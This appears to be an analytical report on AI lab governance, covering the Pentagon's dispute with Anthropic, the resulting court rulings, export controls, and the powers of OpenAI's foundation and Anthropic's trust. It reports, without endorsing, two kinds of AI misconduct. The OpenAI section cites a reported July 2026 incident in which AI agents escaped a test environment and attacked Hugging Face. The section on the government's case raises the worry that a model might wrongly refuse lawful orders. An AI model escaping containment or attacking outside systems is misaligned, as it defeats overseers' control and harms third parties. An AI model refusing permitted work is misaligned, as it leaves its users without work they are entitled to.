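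Neither company needed anyone's permission to change its rules. A usage policy binds customers, but the lab can rewrite it at any time. Google's principles, much like OpenAI's Charter, were a public promise not backed by a contract. Employees can still object. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, but they had less success than the protesters of 2018.

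A ban on all military use also covers medical logistics, translation and protecting networks from hackers, so a board might reasonably replace it with a narrower ban on the uses it objects to. However, neither company's new wording was very precise. OpenAI kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons, but that ban could be read to include or exclude software that guides an interceptor to a drone.

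### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and some other countries. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could still use it through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic then barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported country, wherever it operates. It argued that the law in those countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries could use Claude to help develop military systems or rival models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

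Anthropic's rule clearly covers a Singapore company that a Beijing company owns outright. Chains of companies are harder to classify. Suppose the Beijing company owns 60% of the Singapore company, which in turn owns 60% of a company in London. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36% of the London one, which is under the threshold. But the Beijing company can outvote the other owners at both steps, so it controls the London company. The rule also refers to control, so it probably applies here, although Anthropic has not published a method for counting such stakes.

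The rule restricts customers based on who owns them, so Anthropic can refuse an account before any misuse. It also shuts out subsidiaries that want Claude for ordinary office work. Anthropic has to know who the owners are, which is difficult when they hold their shares through private companies or when the applicant lies. Anthropic later linked fraudulent accounts to distillation by Chinese developers, which suggests that determined users still gained access.

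### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. It did not believe Claude was safe for either use.

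The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 added to the tension. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its own technology's role in the operation. Anthropic has suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Later that month Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.

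Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Banning Claude as a danger is hard to reconcile with requisitioning it as a necessity.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. No American company had received such a designation before. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

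In a memorandum giving the department's reasons, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and its questions about the operation abroad, which he said had raised concern that the company might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws these details from the appeals court's opinion.

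### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which defines supply-chain risk narrowly | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines it broadly |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the designation | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend it |
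| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its views | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Latest known position | Government's appeal still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing still open in November |

Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case. In March she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Her final judgment in August also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". According to Weinger's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026),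 she also pointed out that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would hardly have done if it feared sabotage.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its use. The law does not require a bad motive, he wrote, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot stay on an old version for ever.

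That reply is right about future versions, but it applies to nearly every AI supplier, since they all decide how their next model will behave. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", so the word should cover only deliberate, deceptive acts and not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

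The Washington majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so both rulings can stand on the definitions. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic's speech, while the majority found that it had responded to the rejected contract term.

For now, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's systems. Other agencies can use it, and contractors can use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government had already retreated somewhat from Hegseth's order in the San Francisco case, where its lawyers said that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

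Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

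Congress could settle the matter sooner. *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the San Francisco hearing on 30 July, mentions a defence bill that would bar the government from designating an American company for declining contract terms. The bill would help Anthropic only if it also covered the 2018 law, on which the surviving designation depends.

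### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It said the contract respected Anthropic's two limits and a third, on automated decisions with serious consequences. The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control.

Critics replied that this was a promise to follow the existing rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban weapons that select their own targets. So the Pentagon could approve a weapon that Anthropic's terms would have forbidden, and the OpenAI contract might allow it. OpenAI said the contract locked in the rules in force at signing, so the government could not loosen the limits later by changing its policy.

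A few days later OpenAI added a clearer ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, which also covers personal data the government buys from companies. Altman admitted that the original announcement looked rushed and opportunistic. The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety systems and its security-cleared staff involved. If the Pentagon keeps to this arrangement, OpenAI may be better able to notice a breach than Anthropic was, though its written limits are probably weaker.

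Google accepted looser terms, The Information reported in April 2026. The contract reportedly lets the government use Google's models for any lawful purpose. It states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation. It also requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If the report is accurate, Google's directors can express a preference about these uses but cannot enforce it, except perhaps by ending the contract.

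The government's two largest alternatives to Claude therefore came with at least some language about the same two uses. The Pentagon apparently objected less to what Anthropic's limits covered than to who would have the final say.

### The export controls of June 2026

The government also restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models. By mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5, which specialises in cybersecurity, and Claude Fable 5. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls unprecedented.

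These export controls affected Americans too, although such controls are meant for foreign buyers. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the government allowed some American companies to use Mythos again on 26 June. Americans may have lost access because American export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A lab that serves millions of people over a network may be unable to separate them by nationality, and would then have to switch the model off for everyone.

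The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026, for Fox Business) reported that the department had finished a review of national security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Anthropic had still not been told the reason for the controls. Both accounts could be true, since a department can review a concern without explaining it to the company. The controls came after the Pentagon dispute began, but the timing alone is poor evidence of retaliation, because a government has reason to worry about a model that is good at hacking regardless of any dispute.

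In February the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to supply a customer it wanted to refuse. This episode matters to a lab's board because the government used a different power, export controls, to stop the company from supplying customers it wanted to serve.

### The government's case

Voters can remove the officials who decide how the military uses its tools, but they cannot remove a supplier's directors. Congress, the courts and the department's own rules already limit what the Pentagon may do. If every supplier added its own limits, a few companies would be making defence policy, and the military would have to follow different rules for each product. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that operational control belongs to the president and the department,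 "not a tech company".

There is also a practical argument that a commander needs to know before an operation starts that the software will work throughout. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing missions to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Even a model without a kill switch could cause this problem if it misread a lawful order as a forbidden one and refused. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

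These arguments justify the Pentagon in refusing to buy Claude, but they give less support for banning contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The majority answered that contractors had built Claude into many systems and that Hegseth could exclude it from all of them instead of examining each one.

### Anthropic's case

Companies ordinarily decide what to sell and on what terms. Anthropic declined to supply its own model for autonomous weapons, but it did not try to stop the government from building them or from buying another lab's model for them. The Pentagon had signed a contract that included Anthropic's restrictions, and could have bargained for broader rights at the start if it wanted them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the dispute exposed a conflict in the Pentagon's approach to acquiring rights in military AI, only months after the department had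 published a guide to the subject.

Anthropic also knows a lot about how Claude fails, and it says today's AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A manufacturer that believes its product will kill the wrong people has a strong moral reason not to sell it for that use, even to a lawful buyer.

The argument about surveillance is that the law has not kept up with what models can do. American agencies can lawfully buy data about people's movements and online habits from brokers. They used to need many analysts to make sense of it, which limited how many people they could follow. A model could combine the same records into profiles of nearly everyone. Permitting "all lawful uses" might therefore allow a kind of surveillance that Congress has never debated.

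The weakness in Anthropic's position is that its directors do not answer to any elected official. Its two limits have wide appeal, but the same freedom to set limits would let another lab refuse to help defend an ally it disliked. Competition is the usual remedy, but it works only while the government has other good models to choose from.

### Facts that would help to settle it

Test results would help most with the argument about weapons. If Claude identified targets more accurately than trained soldiers in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tried to deceive it, Anthropic's safety objection would be much weaker. A high error rate would strengthen the objection and give the Pentagon its own reason to agree. Neither side has published such tests.

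NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two limits would have barely affected its plans, and it objected to them on principle. But intentions change, and planning documents or a record of requests that Claude had refused would be better evidence of what the Pentagon planned than a public statement.

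The sabotage claim depends on technical details an independent engineer could check. If Anthropic cannot reach a model on a classified network, the remaining risk is in new versions, which the Pentagon can test before installing them. If Anthropic's staff or its cloud partners can change a model already in use, Michael's concern is much more serious. A full account of what Anthropic asked Palantir after the Venezuela operation would show whether the company was seeking information or threatening to withdraw support.

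## Late 2025 and 2026: who inside a lab can refuse a use

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, its chief executive announced the refusal himself. A use the chief executive wants is harder to stop, because someone else has to find out about it and have the power to refuse it. At OpenAI a nonprofit has that power, and at Anthropic a trust shares it with the founders. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, whoever controls the parent company has it.

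### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. It owns only 26% of the shares, but it can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general in October 2025, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

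If the corporation approved a licence that the foundation rejected, the foundation could replace the directors, and the new board could end the licence. The corporation might then owe damages for breach of contract, and it could not recall any weights the partner had already received.

Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, announced a further condition requiring the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. That should make a dangerous but profitable deal easier to refuse. It helps less with something like an AI companion designed to keep lonely people talking, because the directors would first have to agree that loneliness is a safety issue.

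The foundation would probably hear about any large deal, since nine of its 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board. But those nine might already have approved it. The other two would then have to change the minds of at least four colleagues to get a majority against it.

### The committee that can halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a narrower power. Under the memorandum, it can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures. It can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so it doesn't have to show that management broke a rule.

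The committee does have to know what management is doing. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. In 2022 OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to report an earlier safety board's decisions, and he reportedly misstated them. The committee can avoid that problem if the staff group sends it every assessment directly.

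A committee also can't act on something the staff have missed. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment undetected and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The campaigners say OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team shortly beforehand. They also question whether the foundation has given the committee enough staff, as the memorandum requires.

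The committee's power to halt a release may not cover models licensed to a partner. The committee could block the release of a model that can attack power grids, but Microsoft might still claim the model under its licence. To prevent that, the committee would have to argue that supplying a partner counts as a release, or that refusing is a change to safety procedures. It would have even less basis for objecting if one of Altman's companies wanted a model that OpenAI already sold to everyone.

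### Are OpenAI's directors too conflicted to refuse?

The campaigners' main objection is that OpenAI has asked the same people to protect the mission and to increase the company's value. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. The campaigners had written to the attorney general in May that the structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight".

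They also list directors' personal interests. Altman and Adam D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that OpenAI counts among its "Frontier Partners". Sierra is more relevant because, as a partner, it presumably receives technology from OpenAI, whereas Cerebras mainly supplies it. Taylor can step aside when Sierra comes up, and OpenAI has an audit committee for such conflicts, but the committee's members would still be judging a company run by their board's chairman.

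OpenAI has responded to the worry about overlapping boards mainly through appointments. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He also attends the corporation's board meetings as an observer without a vote, so he can hear about a deal before the corporation signs it.

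The campaigners reply that the memorandum obliged OpenAI to add a foundation-only director within a year, and that OpenAI did so about six weeks before the deadline, during the uproar over Hugging Face. But OpenAI's motive for appointing Christiano has little bearing on how he will vote. A better objection is that he and Kolter are only two of 11 directors.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

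The overlap has a benefit, because a completely separate foundation board would depend on the corporation for its information, much as the directors of 2023 depended on Altman. OpenAI could keep most of that benefit and remove much of the conflict by giving foundation-only directors a majority and letting all of them observe the corporation's meetings, as Christiano does.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

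Anthropic separated votes from ownership before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
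| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class N shares prevent the cloud companies from voting in board elections. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both have contracts with Anthropic that give them other influence, but neither can vote for a director who would be more generous to its cloud business.

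The founders control the general vote through the single Class F share, however much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, which together come to roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and each has promised to give away 80% of their holding. Together they would then own about 2%, and each would have less to lose by turning down a lucrative deal. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from documents filed with the prospectus, that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

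The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and four were filled in October. The four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trustees choose their own successors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That may matter when the trustees have to judge what a partner could do with a model.

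### What the trust would hear about

Before the share sale, an unusual rule in Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trustees in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter on the forum LessWrong. If the new charter keeps that rule, the trustees should learn of a deal to hand over powerful weights in time to do something about it. The rule probably would not cover hosted access, a small model or advice from Anthropic's engineers.

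The trustees cannot simply veto the transfer. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and change the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article from four days before the filing, said the trust could block important decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects, or has a direct veto only over a few fundamental changes.

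The trustees and the directors both depend on management to tell them how ordinary customers use Claude. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee could ask for regular reports on how partners and large customers use Claude, and the trustees could favour directors who insist on those reports.

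### If the trust and the founders disagree

Suppose a robotics company wants a copy of Claude's weights. The founders support the deal and the trustees oppose it.

A licence normally goes to the board rather than to a shareholder vote, so the founders' 50.1% would not decide the outcome. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share lets them elect the other three. If all four of the trust's directors vote against the licence, it fails even if the other three vote for it.

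The trust loses that advantage when one of its seats is empty, as one was in early October 2026. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. If the vote had split three to three, the charter then in force would have let the chief executive break the tie, so Amodei could have approved the licence unless he had a conflict of interest, such as owning part of the robotics company. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an extra approval requirement, which could make it slower to fill.

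The four directors might also support the deal. They owe their duties to Anthropic and are not the trustees' delegates. The trustees could remove them and elect others, but would have to find willing replacements before Anthropic handed over the model weights.

The founders could respond by trying to overrule the trust. When Anthropic set it up, the company's lawyers said that a supermajority of stockholders would act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). A paper that Fortune (2026) described in June rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that such a supermajority could terminate the trust.

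The new share classes change who would supply those votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The employees' Class E shares could therefore decide such a vote, although employees vote on little else. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that the employees' shares would serve as a tie-breaker on some issues.

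Employees are an uncertain check on the founders. Many own ordinary shares and would gain from a profitable licence, and they work for the people asking for their votes. But Google's staff forced the company out of a military contract in 2018, and Anthropic has recruited many people who care about its mission. Employees who leave for a competitor, even in protest, lose their Class E shares and the votes that come with them.

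A majority of the founders would also have to agree. If they don't, Class F votes are generally cast in the same proportions as Class A votes, so a 60% to 40% split among Class A holders would decide the whole general vote by the same margin. A serious split among the founders would in effect give their voting power to the public investors whom Class F was designed to keep from taking control.

| Dispute | Likely result |
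|---|---|
| The founders want a licence and the trust's four directors oppose it | The board refuses it, 4–3 |
| The same dispute with one of the trust's seats empty | A 3–3 tie, which the chief executive can break unless he has a conflict |
| The founders want a merger and the trust's four directors oppose it | The board refuses to put it to shareholders |
| The trust's directors want a merger and the founders oppose it | The founders vote it down as shareholders |
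| The founders and employees agree to overrule the trust | The founders win |

The trust therefore has a stronger position than the founders on a single deal, as long as it keeps its seats filled and acts quickly, but a weaker one in a long dispute if the employees support the founders. The balance will shift if the founders leave, because the Class F share disappears once the number of founders at their company has been below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

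Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for this role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

### Labs where one owner decides

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. It belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes together through shares with extra voting rights. Google's managers can learn about almost any use of DeepMind's models on Google's own systems and can stop it. If the managers want a use that DeepMind's researchers reject, the researchers can argue, appeal to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, or resign.

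At Meta the decision ultimately rests with Mark Zuckerberg. He is chief executive and chairs the board, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that he has super-voting shares. These give him a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who overrule him.

xAI once had a public purpose written into its legal form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up its status as a public benefit corporation the year before, which released its directors from the duty to weigh that purpose against profit. Since the merger, xAI's models have been under the authority of SpaceX's board, and Musk has long held most of SpaceX's votes.

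A controlling owner can be very effective at refusing a use. Zuckerberg could stop publishing Meta's weights even if other investors thought it would cost them money, while the directors of a company with scattered shareholders might fear losing their seats if they did the same. But nobody else can refuse a use the owner wants.

Affiliated ventures make this worse, because the same person may run both the supplier and the customer, as Musk would if Tesla wanted xAI's best model for its robots. SpaceX's other shareholders could complain that Tesla had paid too little, but they would have no obvious claim against the robots themselves.

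### Auditors and whistleblowers

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and follow from an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

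As announced, these commitments appear to cover model safety but not a lab's deals with partners or executives' ventures. The January standards could change that. For instance, if they required two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, an auditor would have reason to ask where each copy had gone and who had approved it. An auditor who found a copy at the chief executive's start-up could tell the directors but could not force its return.

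Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of large labs who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Labs may not punish them for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the lab has broken SB 53's requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain AI abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

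The largest labs must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter, withholding a report from any director accused in it. The board can therefore learn of problems without relying on the chief executive.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover partner deals and affiliated ventures only when they create a catastrophic risk. A safety engineer who learned that a partner was about to receive model weights capable of designing a biological weapon would probably be protected. A licensing lawyer who discovered the chief executive's secret stake in that partner would not, because the lawyer's job does not include managing safety risks. California's general whistleblower law might protect the lawyer, but only for reporting a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic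 risk, so it offers little protection to an employee who objects to a lawful military use.

### Which body can stop which route

In the table below, "through directors" means that the body cannot decide the matter itself but can replace the directors who do.

| Route | OpenAI's foundation | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | A controlling owner | Auditors and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
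| Partner's licence | Likely to know; can stop it through directors | Can act only on safety grounds | May get notice if powerful weights will move; can stop it through directors | Can refuse | May expose a safety danger; cannot stop the deal |
| Executive's affiliated venture | Depends on disclosure; can stop it through directors | Can act only on safety grounds | Depends on disclosure, unless powerful weights will move; can stop it through directors | Can refuse, but may own the venture | May expose a safety danger; not designed to find conflicts of interest |
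| Departing staff | Cannot stop them | Can demand tighter security, but staff keep what they know | Cannot stop them | Can offer more pay, but cannot stop them | Auditors may check who can see secrets |
| Customer or government | Depends on reports; can change the usage policy through directors | Can halt a model's release, but probably not one customer's use | Depends on reports; can change the usage policy through directors | Can change the policy or close an account | Staff may report catastrophic dangers, excluding lawful federal activity |
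| Distillation | Can demand better account checks through directors | Can demand better checks if it treats copying as a safety risk | Can demand better account checks through directors | Can order better checks | Auditors may test the checks |
| Theft | Can demand better security through directors | Can demand better security | Can demand better security through directors | Can pay for better security | Auditors may test security; staff may report serious failures |
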